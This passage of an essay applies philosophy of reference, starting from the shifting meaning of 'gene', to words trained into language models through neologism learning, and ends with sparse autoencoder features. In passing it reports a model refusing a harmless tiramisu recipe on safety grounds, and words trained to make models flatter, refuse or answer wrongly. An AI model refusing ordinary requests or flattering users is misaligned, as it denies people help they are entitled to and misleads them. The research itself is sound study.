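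Geneticists sometimes found crossing over between mutations that they had assigned to a single gene. They could either split the gene in two or give up the rule that crossing over never divides a gene. Benzer's cis-trans test, which checks whether two mutations damage the same function, gave them a clear way to count the longer piece as one gene. Beadle's work on bread mould added another description of a gene, as the piece of chromosome that directs the production of one enzyme. Molecular biologists later changed "enzyme" to "protein chain".

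Benzer's unit usually coincides with the protein-coding unit, but not always. If two mutations each change one amino acid in the same enzyme, and both altered enzymes still partly work, an organism with one mutation on each copy of the chromosome may look normal. Benzer's test would then assign the mutations to different genes, although both lie in the DNA that codes for one enzyme. A geneticist could avoid this result by examining the enzyme instead of the organism's appearance, but would give up the visible traits from which classical genetics started.

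Kitcher concludes that there is no single correct way to divide a chromosome into genes. The smallest functional unit is the triplet of bases that codes for one amino acid, and the largest are long stretches that code for several protein chains, which together shape a visible trait. Biologists can choose whichever unit suits their work. The ambiguity does little harm because, unlike geneticists in the 1930s, they can always say in molecular terms which piece of DNA they mean.

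Brigandt (2005), in *An Alternative to Kitcher’s Theory of Conceptual Progress*, objects that Kitcher never shows that these descriptions determined what "gene" referred to. Beadle may have been just making a claim about genes, using a word that already had a referent. Kitcher appeals to the speaker's main intention, but a scientist who believes that a description fits the thing in front of him intends to refer both to that thing and to whatever fits the description, so neither is the main intention. Psillos had made this criticism in 1997. Kitcher thus faces the same problem as the descriptive theory, which is how to separate the beliefs that define a term from those that are merely about its referent.

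### How Bateson could argue with Morgan

William Bateson rejected Morgan's theory that genes are parts of chromosomes, and his own presence-and-absence theory was wrong. If Bateson's words referred only to things that fitted his whole theory, he and Morgan were not disagreeing about anything. Yet he understood Morgan's theory well enough to argue against it.

The philosopher Richard Burian proposed in 1985 that the two men shared a schematic description of genes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a description identifies genes by their effects and leaves open what they are made of. An example is Johannsen's "something" in the gametes that helps to determine a property of the organism. Each research group then adds the details it needs to decide what counts as one gene in an experiment. Burian's proposal can explain why geneticists with different theories could argue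 about the same thing, and why their detailed definitions kept changing.

A schematic description may fit too many things. For example, material in the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, can also affect what offspring inherit. A geneticist could exclude this material by specifying that genes lie on chromosomes, but Bateson denied that they do.

### Did bacteria have genes in 1940?

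In the 1940s biologists discussed whether bacteria and viruses have genes, and they now agree that both do. Weber uses this case to test the simple view that "gene" kept the same referent. He asks whether the word already applied to bacterial genes around 1940, before anyone had discovered them.

A defender of the causal theory should say that "gene" kept its referent, just as "water" applied to H₂O in 1750. Meaning finitists would say that there was no fact of the matter until biologists decided. They could say the same of the platypus. Naturalists argued about whether to call it a mammal because it seemed to combine features of mammals, reptiles and birds. Weber looks for something in the genetics of 1940 that could have settled the question about "gene" without a decision.

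Weber starts from a version of Stanford and Kitcher's account, in which a word refers to whatever underlies a list of identifying properties in a set of samples. For "gene", the samples are strains of fruit fly and a few other organisms. He lists seven properties by which Morgan's group could have identified genes, and most of them were missing or hard to find in bacteria.

| Property of genes in fruit flies | Did bacteria show it? |
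|---|---|
| They lie in a line on chromosomes | No, bacteria have no chromosomes of the sort that biologists saw in dividing fly cells |
| They follow Mendel's patterns of inheritance, including known variants such as sex linkage | No |
| They show linkage to other genes on the same chromosome | Something similar, but only in contrived experiments |
| They cross over roughly in proportion to their distance apart | Something similar, but only in contrived experiments |
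| A normal copy of one gene can make up for a defect in its partner, so defects in two different genes need not add up to a failure | Only in special set-ups, such as infecting one bacterium with two mutant viruses |
| They mutate, either spontaneously or because of radiation or chemicals | Yes |
| They cause heritable differences when they mutate | Yes, for example resistance to a virus |

Weber counts only mutation as a property that bacteria showed from the start. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück demonstrated it in 1943 with bacteria that became resistant to a virus. But they wrote that calling these changes "mutations" did not imply a detailed similarity to mutations in higher organisms, such as flies, and that the similarity "may be merely a formal one".

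A causal theory of reference allows some members of a kind to lack the properties that people first used to identify it. Stearic acid, for example, is an acid although it does not taste sour. If one underlying feature helps to cause all seven properties in flies, "gene" could refer to everything with that feature, including parts of bacteria that lack some of the seven.

Coding for proteins or RNA, the obvious candidate, does not explain Mendel's ratios. The ratios come from the way chromosomes line up and separate when germ cells form, and noncoding DNA goes through the same process. Removing Mendel's patterns and the chromosomes from the list would bring back the qua-problem, because the remaining properties would no longer exclude other things involved in heredity, such as factors in the cytoplasm.

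Weber also considers a more precise description of what genes do. The philosopher Ken Waters distinguishes causes that actually vary in a population, and so account for differences, from causes that could vary but do not. Differences in DNA sequence help explain why a cell's proteins differ from one another. The enzyme that copies DNA into RNA does not explain this if it is the same throughout the cell, even though it is necessary for making every protein. The agents that join a gene's coding parts in different ways also explain some of the differences, but a DNA sequence can take far more forms than these agents can, so it determines the product more specifically. Weber suggests that genes are the most specific of the causes that actually make a difference to the RNA and proteins in a cell.

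This description covers bacterial genes, but nobody in Morgan's laboratory had it in mind or could have. Without it, geneticists could only point to fly genes and say "anything else that does the same thing", which is ambiguous because fly genes do many things. Weber compares this to pointing at one's chest and naming "that thumping thing, and everything else with the same function". A heart thumps, gives off heat and produces carbon dioxide, so the speaker must specify that the function is pumping blood. Someone who points at a glass of water can name whatever has the same *structure* without knowing what the structure is, but Weber doubts that a speaker can name things by a shared function without knowing what the function is.

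People talked about hearts before William Harvey showed in the seventeenth century that the heart pumps blood around the body, but they could recognise a heart by its shape and position. Geneticists in 1940 could not recognise a gene by its structure. Even knowing that genes are made of DNA would not have let them do so, since much DNA does not belong to any gene.

### Floating reference

Weber concludes that in 1940 "gene" applied only to the genes of the fruit fly and of organisms sufficiently like it. The word's extension shifted as geneticists took up new organisms and techniques, which Weber calls "floating reference". Crossing experiments first gave the word a broad extension, which narrowed when geneticists required genes to lie on chromosomes. It broadened when they included bacteria and viruses, and narrowed again when they defined genes as sequences that code for proteins.

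He attributes these shifts to the nature of genes. All water molecules are alike, and a molecule is H₂O whatever surrounds it. But genes vary enormously, and a stretch of human DNA that works as a gene in a human cell does nothing in most other kinds of cell. "Gene" is also a general category that includes the fruit fly's white gene, just as "species" includes *Homo sapiens*. Evolution keeps producing new genes and species, which have no predetermined places like those of the chemical elements in the periodic table. Biologists can therefore draw the boundaries of such categories in several reasonable ways and redraw them when their aims change.

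Weber counts it as an advantage of his view that it makes many statements of classical genetics true. "All genes are in the cell nucleus" is false in the present sense of "gene", because bacteria have genes but no nucleus, and some plant and animal genes are outside the nucleus, in mitochondria and chloroplasts. But the sentence was true if "gene" referred only to the genes that geneticists could then study. Weber finds no sign that Morgan's group meant its theory to cover all living things.

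Hartry Field's idea of partial reference is a rival way to credit past scientists with true beliefs. On this view, "gene" referred partly to each of several things. Christina McLeish thinks Field allows too few truths by requiring a statement to be true on every interpretation, and she proposes that one suitable interpretation is enough. Weber replies that her rule allows too many truths. "All genes obey Mendel's laws of segregation and independent assortment" is true of some group of genes, so it would count as true under her rule, although geneticists knew by 1916 that it was false. This is a good objection to McLeish's version, but not to Field's stricter one.

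Floating reference has its own problem, because similar reasoning implies that a European who had seen only white swans spoke the truth when he said that all swans are white. His word "swan" would not have covered the black swans of Australia. Most people would say that the black swans proved him wrong. Weber could answer that a bacterium differs from a fly much more than a black swan differs from a white one. Still, biologists who asked in the 1940s whether bacteria have genes could not yet answer the question. If their word "gene" covered only flies and similar organisms, the answer was simply no, and the biologists who later said yes were answering a different question.

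Weber gives good reasons to think that nothing in 1940 made the answer yes. His argument that the answer was no is weaker, because it relies mainly on interpreting past statements so that they come out true. It is at least as plausible that the word's meaning left the question open.

### The white gene

The claim that the referent stayed the same is much more plausible for particular genes. Weber readily accepts that when Morgan talked about the fruit fly's white gene, he referred to the same class of DNA sequences that FlyBase, the fruit fly database, now lists under that name. Similarly, "planet" came to include the Earth after Copernicus, and astronomers excluded Pluto in 2006, but "Mars" has referred to the same object throughout.

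Waters attributes this continuity to the general principle that a genetic difference explains a difference between organisms, which he thinks classical and molecular geneticists both rely on. A change in the white gene, for example, explains why one fly has white eyes and its sister has red ones, but a gene alone does not explain the whole trait. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, molecular biologists could locate such a difference in the DNA once they had the right tools.

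They also relied on the older methods to find the DNA. Weber shows that researchers used the classical concept to identify the genes that organise the fruit fly embryo before cloning these genes (isolating and copying their DNA) and describing them chemically. This would be very surprising if classical geneticists had been talking about nothing, or about something unrelated to DNA sequences.

Classical geneticists' methods did not always lead to what a molecular biologist would call a gene. A difference that shows up in crosses may lie in a region that controls when a gene is active, or in one that only keeps other regions apart. It may even be a rearrangement of a whole chromosome. Brigandt points out that some classical genes are not molecular genes, and vice versa. So geneticists could track particular differences in the hereditary material while the category "gene" changed.

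### What the concept helps to explain

Brigandt thinks that reference can't account for progress in genetics. Even if Morgan and a molecular biologist were referring to exactly the same things, that would not explain why biologists had good reason to change their concept of the gene. He proposes to describe a concept by the inferences and explanations it supports.

Classical geneticists disagreed about what genes were made of, but they agreed on how to use them to predict the results of a cross. They could also use genes to explain why individuals differed. For example, a fly with the cinnabar mutation has orange eyes because it lacks the normal form of a particular gene. This explains why the fly differs from its relatives, but not how an eye makes its pigment. Population geneticists still use a similar concept because natural selection acts on differences between individuals, and they can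 often study selection without knowing how a gene produces its effects.

To explain how genes work inside cells, molecular biologists need to know how genes are built. In the early 1960s François Jacob and Jacques Monod explained how a bacterium makes the enzymes that digest lactose, the sugar in milk, only when lactose is present. A protein called a repressor normally attaches to the DNA near the enzymes' genes and keeps those genes inactive. Lactose, or a substance derived from it, interacts with the repressor, and the genes become active. Someone who knew genes only by their pattern of inheritance could not have given this explanation, because it depends on one stretch of DNA coding for a protein and another stretch being the place where that protein attaches.

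Brigandt accepts that the referent of "gene" shifted somewhat between classical and molecular genetics. Geneticists did not notice the shift, and he regards it as a mere by-product of a change that let them explain more. In 2010 he expanded his account of concepts, which covered a concept's reference and the inferences it supports, to include its "epistemic goal", which is what scientists want to achieve by using it. On this account, a change in a concept is rational if the new version serves the goal better. The goal can also change gradually, as it did when geneticists moved from predicting inheritance to explaining how genes make their products.

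Brigandt's account explains better than Kitcher's theory why biologists were right to revise the concept, but it does not specify which things the word "gene" applied to at a given time. Brigandt also allows more than one way of counting concepts, so whether classical and molecular geneticists had two concepts or two versions of one depends on what a historian is trying to explain.

### One word, several kinds of gene

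The older concept of the gene is still in use, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Philosophers call it the instrumental gene, because a breeder or doctor can use it to make predictions without knowing what the gene is or exactly where it is. It coexists with the concept of the molecular gene, a stretch of DNA that codes for a protein chain or, in some versions, for a working RNA.

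Lenny Moss draws a similar contrast between what he calls gene-P and gene-D. A gene-P is whatever predicts a certain trait, and its DNA sequence may vary. A gene-D is a resource that an organism uses in its development. It has a definite sequence but doesn't correspond to any single trait, because the organism may use its products in many tissues and at different times.

In Mendel's peas, the gene-P for wrinkled seeds could be any change that stops the plant from making the starch enzyme, and the extra bases in Mendel's variety are only one such change. The gene-D is the sequence that codes for the enzyme, and it contains no plan for a round or wrinkled pea. Moss argues that people go wrong when they combine the two ideas. They take a gene that predicts blue eyes, add that genes are templates for proteins, and conclude that the gene contains instructions for making blue eyes.

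Karola Stotz, Paul Griffiths and their colleagues surveyed biologists and found that those from different fields preferred different concepts of the gene.

The molecular gene has become harder to define. In 2003 biologists began the ENCODE project (the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements), which aims to identify every functional part of the human genome. They found that cells copy most of the genome into RNA, that many of these copies overlap, and that a single product can come from widely separated pieces of DNA. Biologists already knew of such cases but had treated them as exceptions, while the project's results suggested that they were typical.

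In 2007 researchers associated with ENCODE proposed that a gene consists of all the stretches of DNA that together code for a related group of functional products, which may overlap. One identifies a gene by working back from its products to the DNA. If a cell makes one protein from DNA pieces A and B and a related protein from pieces A and C, the gene is A, B and C together, even if other DNA lies between them. The definition excludes regions that only control when the gene is active.

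Many biologists still use the older definition. Curators of genome databases need a standard way to label sequences, so they look for a stretch that begins with a "start" signal for making a protein and ends with a "stop" signal. Some biologists and philosophers have suggested replacing "gene" with more exact terms, but it remains in general use. One proposal would apply the word to the entire process by which a cell makes a product.

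*Experimental philosophy of science* criticises Stotz and Griffiths's studies for focusing almost exclusively on which things count as genes and why, since scientists also use concepts for other purposes. Researchers who study disinformation, for example, borrow mathematical models from the study of viruses, although false rumours are not made of RNA or DNA. Concepts can also help scientists focus on certain features, think of questions, and understand results from other laboratories.

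Doctors and scientists use "gene" for several purposes. A doctor who traces a disease through a family can use the concept to predict who is at risk, and a molecular biologist can then look for the DNA sequence responsible and study what it does in the cell. Both call what they are looking for a gene, although they identify it in different ways. The historians Hans-Jörg Rheinberger and Staffan Müller-Wille argue that the word is useful because it is vague. They say researchers in new fields can adapt it to their needs and still connect their work with that of others.

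The vagueness of "gene" does harm when people apply a conclusion about one sense of the word to another. Biologists who compare genomes often infer that similar protein-coding genes in two species have similar functions. This inference is often unsafe because what a gene does also depends on how the cell processes and uses the gene's products.

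## How is a new word for a machine concept introduced, and what could it refer to?

As geneticists found new ways to identify genes, from breeding experiments to DNA sequences, the referent of "gene" shifted. A new word for a machine concept starts with only one way to identify its referent, because researchers give the word its meaning by training a language model on a fixed set of examples. They can also read every number in the model, whereas geneticists had no such complete access to the organisms they studied. Even so, the new word could refer to at least three different things.

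### Why people might need new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim base their proposal on the premise that people and machines sort the world into different concepts. People have some concepts that a given machine lacks, and vice versa. They expect differences even where human and machine concepts seem to overlap. For example, a model's concept of high-quality code is probably not quite the same as a programmer's.

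They also argue that words capture a useful level of detail. A full record of a network's calculations is exact, but nobody can understand the network by reading it. At the other extreme, people can easily understand that AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, will give up pieces for a better position, but this description is too vague to help anyone control the program or decide when to trust it. The words that last in a language have a level of detail between these extremes, and people can combine them with other words.

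One objection to coining words is that existing words can describe any concept if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true, but ask readers to imagine describing a house every time instead of using the word "house". This is a good reason to coin words, but it does not support the claim in the paper's title that people "can't understand AI" without them. Another objection is that models will come to share human concepts as they improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that machines with superhuman abilities will probably widen the gap between human and machine concepts, because people do not yet know how to do what those machines do.

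### How researchers train a word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the proposal in detail. Neologism learning adds a new word to a language model and trains only that word's embedding, the numbers that represent it in the model's input. It works like this:

1. Add a new token to the model's vocabulary, and copy its starting embedding from an existing word that has nothing to do with the concept.
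2. Freeze everything else in the model.
3. Put the new word into ordinary requests, such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ~short answer." The tilde marks a learned word. The spelling is only for the researchers' convenience, since the model receives nothing but the embedding.
4. Pair each request with a chosen answer, which has the intended property, and a rejected answer, which is usually the model's ordinary reply.
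5. Adjust the embedding in many small steps so that the chosen answers become more probable and the rejected ones less so.

In symbols, the aim is to find the embedding *E* that minimises the average loss over the training set *D*:

$$\min_{E}\ \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\mathcal{L}(x,y^{+},y^{-})\right]$$

Here *x* is the request, *y*⁺ the chosen answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one. The loss depends on how much training has changed the probability of each answer. If *p* is the probability now and *p*₀ the probability before training, the change is

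$$r(y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y^{+})-r(y^{-})]\big)-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,r(y^{+})\big)$$

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The first term gets smaller when the chosen answer gains more than the rejected one, which could happen even if both became less probable, as long as the rejected answer lost more. The second term discourages this by rewarding a rise in the chosen answer's probability. Hewitt and colleagues print a plus sign where this formula implies a minus. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) uses the same loss with the minus sign, which is the version that makes sense.

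The rest of the model stays frozen, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever nobody uses the new word. In this version of the method, the model can read the word but cannot write it.

### Seven words for Gemma

Hewitt and colleagues trained seven words in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. They took 700 questions from a varied collection and had a stronger model answer each one three times, which gave 2,100 training examples per word. The stronger model followed an instruction such as "Be as concise as possible." They then tested each word on 100 other questions and calculated how far it moved Gemma from its ordinary behaviour towards the training answers:

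$$\text{share of gap closed}=\frac{\text{score with the word}-\text{ordinary score}}{\text{training score}-\text{ordinary score}}$$

Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 787 words, for example, and the short training answers averaged 90. With the learned word, Gemma's answers averaged about 55 words, a drop equal to 105% of the gap between those two averages.

The researchers also asked Gemma what each word meant, which they call self-verbalization. They asked it for synonyms and gave it twelve open-ended questions, such as what "~wrong" responses are like. A second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the replies into one long instruction. In plug-in evaluation, they replaced the learned word with a synonym or the long instruction and measured the effect again.

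| Property of the training answers | Learned word | Long verbalization | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long verbalizations did surprisingly well, given that Gemma's training examples contained no descriptions of the words. But they did not come from Gemma alone. In its replies about the "like" word, Gemma often used "like" without mentioning it, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini detected this pattern and added it to the instruction. The synonym figures also reflect the best of several synonyms tested, and the first synonym on each list averaged only 25%.

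### A "lack" answer

In an earlier, informal experiment, the researchers trained a word on single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms, which included "no", "absence" and "lack". In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt recalls that they thought "lack" was a failure because they had wanted something like "short" or "concise".

When the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the single-sentence answers used in training. Asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers and finished with "Repeat." Nobody had trained Gemini-2.5-Flash on the new word, but its median answer also fell, from 37 sentences to 4.

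Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people would consider unrelated but that has a similar effect on models. Not every odd word has this effect. In the later experiment, Gemma generated "record" as a synonym for its single-sentence word, but asking for a "record" answer left the average at 42.8 sentences. Asking for a "text" answer, however, cut it to 17.7, almost as much as "lack" did. "Machine-only" may be too strong, since an English speaker might guess that a "lack answer" leaves things out. Google made both models, so they may respond alike because their training was similar.

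According to Hewitt, directly asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer does not produce the terse tone that the learned word and "lack" produce. The learned word therefore captured something about the training answers that the researchers' description of them left out.

### Words closer to machine concepts

Most of these words name properties that the researchers chose. People already had the word "flattery", and the learned word was a second name for flattery or something close to it. The same is true of five more specific words that Hewitt and colleagues trained, such as one for references to islands and other geographical locations. These results show that people can teach a model a human concept through a new word, but a word for a machine concept has to carry information from the model to people.

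In their earlier paper, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers that a Gemma model rates as good. They had the model answer each question several times and rate its own answers, then used the highest-rated answer as the chosen one and the lowest-rated as the rejected one. Requests for an "extremely ~good" response produced answers that the model rated 3.8 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not ~good", although no training request had contained the negated form. The difference is modest, partly because the model rated most answers 4 out of 5. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not ~good", the model refused on safety grounds, and refusals were often among its lowest-rated answers. The word is a placeholder term because the researchers knew how they had selected the answers but not what the answers had in common.

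Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for answers that a stronger model, Gemini, finds more probable than a reference answer. Anyone with access to Gemini can check whether an answer has this property, but the check does not show what makes the answer more probable. They trained the word, "~likely", together with one for short answers and one for answers with more numbers. These are some of the results:

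| Learned words in the request | Short | More numbers | More probable under Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| "~short" | 74% | 33% | 72% |
| "~likely" | 63% | 29% | 67% |
| "~numerical" | 5% | 97% | 10% |
| "~numerical" and "~likely" | 4% | 77% | 24% |

The word "~likely" seems to be more than a poor synonym for "short", even though asking for short answers produced more probable answers slightly more often than asking for likely ones did. Adding "~likely" to a request for numbers raised the share of more probable answers from 10% to 24% without making more of the answers short. The answers also had fewer numbers, however, which may account for part of the rise.

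The chess program AlphaZero provides a clearer example of a concept that people lacked. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted new chess concepts from it and taught them to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title of some kind. They taught each concept using prototype positions, which are examples of it. All four grandmasters got better at solving such positions. They evidently learned something from the examples, but this does not show that they learned the pattern AlphaZero uses, because a grandmaster might have found a different idea that leads to the same moves.

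### Three things the word could refer to

The first candidate for the referent is the property that the chosen answers share. "~short" would then be an ordinary adjective that applies to all short answers, including those that people write, and it would not refer to anything inside the model. This reading suits the seven words in Gemma well, but it suits words for skills less well. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) describes learned words that improve a model's performance at a particular skill, and answers that draw on the same skill may have little in common in their text.

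The embedding is another candidate. It is the only thing that training changes, and researchers can store and copy it. In Park and colleagues' model, it consists of 4,096 numbers. But the embedding is how the model takes in the word, so calling it the referent is a little like saying that "gene" refers to its own spelling. It would also mean that a word gets a new referent whenever researchers retrain it. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained words for reckless advice about extreme sports and used these words to label harmful examples while training models further. They trained two more words for the same trait in each model, changing only the random seed (the number that sets a training run's random choices), and all the words worked about equally well. If each word referred to its own embedding, none of them would name recklessness.

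The remaining candidate is the internal state that the word triggers and that makes the answers shorter. This comes closest to a machine concept. "~Short" would then be a placeholder for an unknown cause, as "gene" was. The word might also refer to nothing, if several unrelated processes shorten the answers. Only experiments on the model's activations can show which is the case.

Even when the rest of the model is frozen, a trained embedding can supply new information as well as select something the model already has. *Concept Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which a single trained embedding made a frozen model reproduce a long text word for word.

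Sastre and Rosá's experiments suggest how the two cases differ. They trained new words on texts that describe a thing rather than on sample answers. For one word, they used the Wikipedia article on the Eiffel Tower, with the tower's name replaced by the new word. The model could then answer questions about the tower's architect and location, and use the word in jokes and analogies. For another, they used a 35-page article about an invented "Austral Tower" in Montevideo. The model learned that this was a famous tower associated with Montevideo, but it made up names, dates and heights that contradicted the article. The first word apparently gave access to knowledge the model already had, whereas the model had no prior knowledge of the Austral Tower, and the second word's embedding held only a rough outline of the description.

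### Pointing at short answers

Training a word on chosen and rejected answers is much like naming a kind by pointing at samples. The chosen answers serve as the samples, and the rejected answers serve as the counter-samples that Stanford and Kitcher added to the causal theory. But a person who points at a tiger usually intends to name an animal, while training involves no such intention. According to Hewitt and colleagues, the word comes to mean whatever lowers the loss.

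This raises the qua-problem, which is that any sample belongs to many kinds. The short answers that Hewitt and colleagues used to train Gemma differed from the rejected ones in more than length. For instance, a stronger model wrote the short answers, while Gemma wrote the long ones. The new word could have referred to any property that separates the two groups. One could try to distinguish these possibilities with further examples.

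| What "~short" might pick out | An answer that would separate it from shortness |
|---|---|
| Conciseness | A 400-word answer to a hard question with nothing to cut |
| Plain formatting | A long answer without headings or lists |
| A blunt tone | A short answer that opens with a warm greeting |
| The stronger model's style | A long answer by the stronger model |

Park and colleagues ruled out the last possibility. They trained a "~short" word in another model, Mistral 7B, and used GPT-4o-mini to write both the chosen and the rejected answers. They asked for fewer than 50 words in the chosen answers and 400 to 450 in the rejected ones. Mistral's answers averaged 53 words with the learned word and 303 without it. Many of the answers with the word were longer than 50 words, so Park and colleagues infer that it does not stand for a strict 50-word limit. This is probably right, but a model that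 had learned the limit and counted badly would give similar results. The experiment also does not distinguish brevity from conciseness or bluntness.

Africa and Holmes tried to solve the problem with matched pairs, in which two answers to the same request differ mainly in the trait they wanted to name. But even careful pairs can differ in other traits. To train a word for harassment, they paired toxic replies with civil versions written by another model, so the replies differed in style as well as toxicity. They suspect that training never separated the two in the word's meaning.

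More counter-samples would narrow the possibilities, but any finite set of answers shares many properties. The hidden structure of water helps settle what "water" refers to, even if nobody knows that structure yet. A short answer has no such hidden structure, so if anything unseen can settle what "~short" refers to, it is in the model that produces the answers. This is a reason to take the model's internal state seriously as a candidate referent.

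### The model's own description

A self-verbalization is a description, so the descriptive theory suggests that the learned word refers to whatever fits what the model says about it. The reply in which Gemma listed "lack" shows why this rule is risky. Gemma began by falsely claiming that the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and made up a pronunciation. On the causal theory, these errors don't change what the word refers to, just as a man can refer to the Roman orator Cicero while misremembering who taught him the name.

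Some descriptions seem to reflect the embedding's starting point more than its training. The researchers started the word for short answers from the embedding of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding". They started the "like" word from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". Although the starting words were supposed to be neutral, asking for an "accurate" answer closed 27% of the gap for short answers, so a synonym can have some of the intended effect without describing what the word came to mean through training.

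Africa and Holmes found that a model can use a word correctly and still describe it badly. After training, three larger models could tell whether a piece of sports advice had the trait and which of two pieces had more of it, with at least 93% accuracy. When Africa and Holmes asked for the word's meaning in one English word, Qwen most often answered "imbalance", though its answers also included "risky" and "careless". Gemma's most frequent answers were "understand" and "lied". OLMo's were "entity" and "object", which are close to "thing", the word from which training had started. If a word referred only to what fits the model's description, OLMo's word would refer to objects in general.

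How researchers train a word also affects whether it works as a name. Someone who understands "short answer" can recognise a short answer as well as give one. In a pilot study with two small Qwen models, Africa and Holmes trained words only through requests of the form "Give me a … answer", as Hewitt and colleagues had done. In 11 of 12 conditions, these words failed tests that required the model to recognise the concept in answers it was shown. Words trained on questions about the concept did much better. Success in a request is therefore weak evidence that the model can use the word as a general name. The study used different models and concepts from those of Hewitt and colleagues, so it does not show that their seven words would fail.

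### The same effect without the same referent

Plug-in evaluation checks a description by its effect, a sensible precaution when a model may be inventing its answers. But two expressions can have the same effect and refer to different things. The candidate in Molière's comedy said that rhubarb and senna both have a purgative power. If a doctor replaced "rhubarb" with "senna" in a prescription, the patient would still be purged, even though the two words name different plants.

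The word for wrong answers shows how this can happen with a model. The researchers had asked for training answers that were "factually wrong, fatally flawed, or otherwise incorrect". The long verbalization was instead an instruction for Gemma to reply with a randomly selected word or a random string of characters. It closed 127% of the gap, more than the learned word itself, because a random string also scores high for wrongness. But an instruction to produce random strings does not describe factual errors. Measuring more effects, such as whether the answer consists of full sentences, would expose this mismatch.

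A description can also fail plug-in evaluation even though it means the right thing, as the English word "recasting" would. Recasting is a language teacher's technique of repeating a pupil's sentence in corrected form without pointing out the mistake. When Sastre and Rosá asked a model to correct pupils' errors by recasting, it recast only 17% of the faulty sentences and explicitly corrected 78%. A new word trained on definitions of recasting raised the recasting rate to 62%.

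Even a perfect match would not show which of the three candidates the learned word refers to. For single-sentence answers, the learned word and the long verbalization each closed 98% of the gap. The verbalization is an instruction to give "a single, complete sentence", so it describes the answer and not anything inside Gemma. The scores would be the same whether the learned word refers to a property of answers, in which case it may well pick out the same thing as the verbalization, or to the internal state that makes Gemma's answers short, in which case it does not.

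## Is there one thing inside the model behind the effects?

A learned word such as "~short" names an internal cause only if the same thing inside Gemma shortens answers to many different requests. The word's embedding might trigger a single state that shortens every answer. Or it might trigger one process for recipes and another for career advice. The word might then name nothing inside the model, as "phlogiston" named nothing in burning bodies.

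### What researchers call a feature

Researchers who look for such internal causes usually call them "features", but they use the word for several things:

- A neuron, which is a single unit of the network. In early work on image recognition, some neurons seemed to respond to the colour red or to vertical edges.
- A direction, which is a particular mix of many activations. One can picture a layer's activations as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a direction as one way the point can move.
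- A dictionary element, which is one direction from a list that an algorithm has learned.
- A circuit part, which carries out one step of a computation within a larger group of connected parts.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses "feature" even more broadly, for any subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent), whether or not it means anything. Some writers also use "feature" for what the model represents, such as positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends calling the internal part the "vehicle" and the thing it represents the "content". "~Short" could likewise refer to either a state of Gemma or the brevity of the answers.

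Researchers also disagree about whether a model has one correct set of features. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them. They think a good explanation must match the model's activations at each layer as well as its outputs, and they argue that there is a single ideal explanation of this kind. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. A biologist can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single event or explain it by channels opening and closing in the cell's membrane, and neither description is the only real one. Williams and colleagues would choose a decomposition by its purpose, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception.

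Matching the activations may not settle the dispute, because two different lists of features can add up to nearly the same activations. Experiments could test whether this happens in practice.

### Can a feature be split?

Most of these experiments use sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many parts that are rarely active. A sparse autoencoder learns a list of directions, called a dictionary, and approximates a layer's activations *x* as a sum:

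$$x\approx f_1d_1+f_2d_2+\dots+f_md_m+b$$

Each *d* is a direction, each *f* is the amount of it present, and *b* is a constant. Training makes the sum as close to *x* as possible while keeping nearly all the amounts at zero for any piece of text. The researcher chooses the length of the dictionary, *m*, and has some control over how many amounts can be nonzero at once.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders find "canonical" features, meaning a set that is unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller features). To test completeness, they trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If adding a feature improved the approximation, the smaller dictionary had lacked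 that information. If it worsened the approximation, the feature duplicated something already there. Many features were new. For example, the dictionary of 1,536 had a feature for the phrase "make sure" with no close match in the dictionary of 768.

To test whether features can be broken into simpler parts, researchers trained one autoencoder on the 49,152 directions learned by another. It represented each direction as a mix of about four simpler ones from a list of 2,304. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

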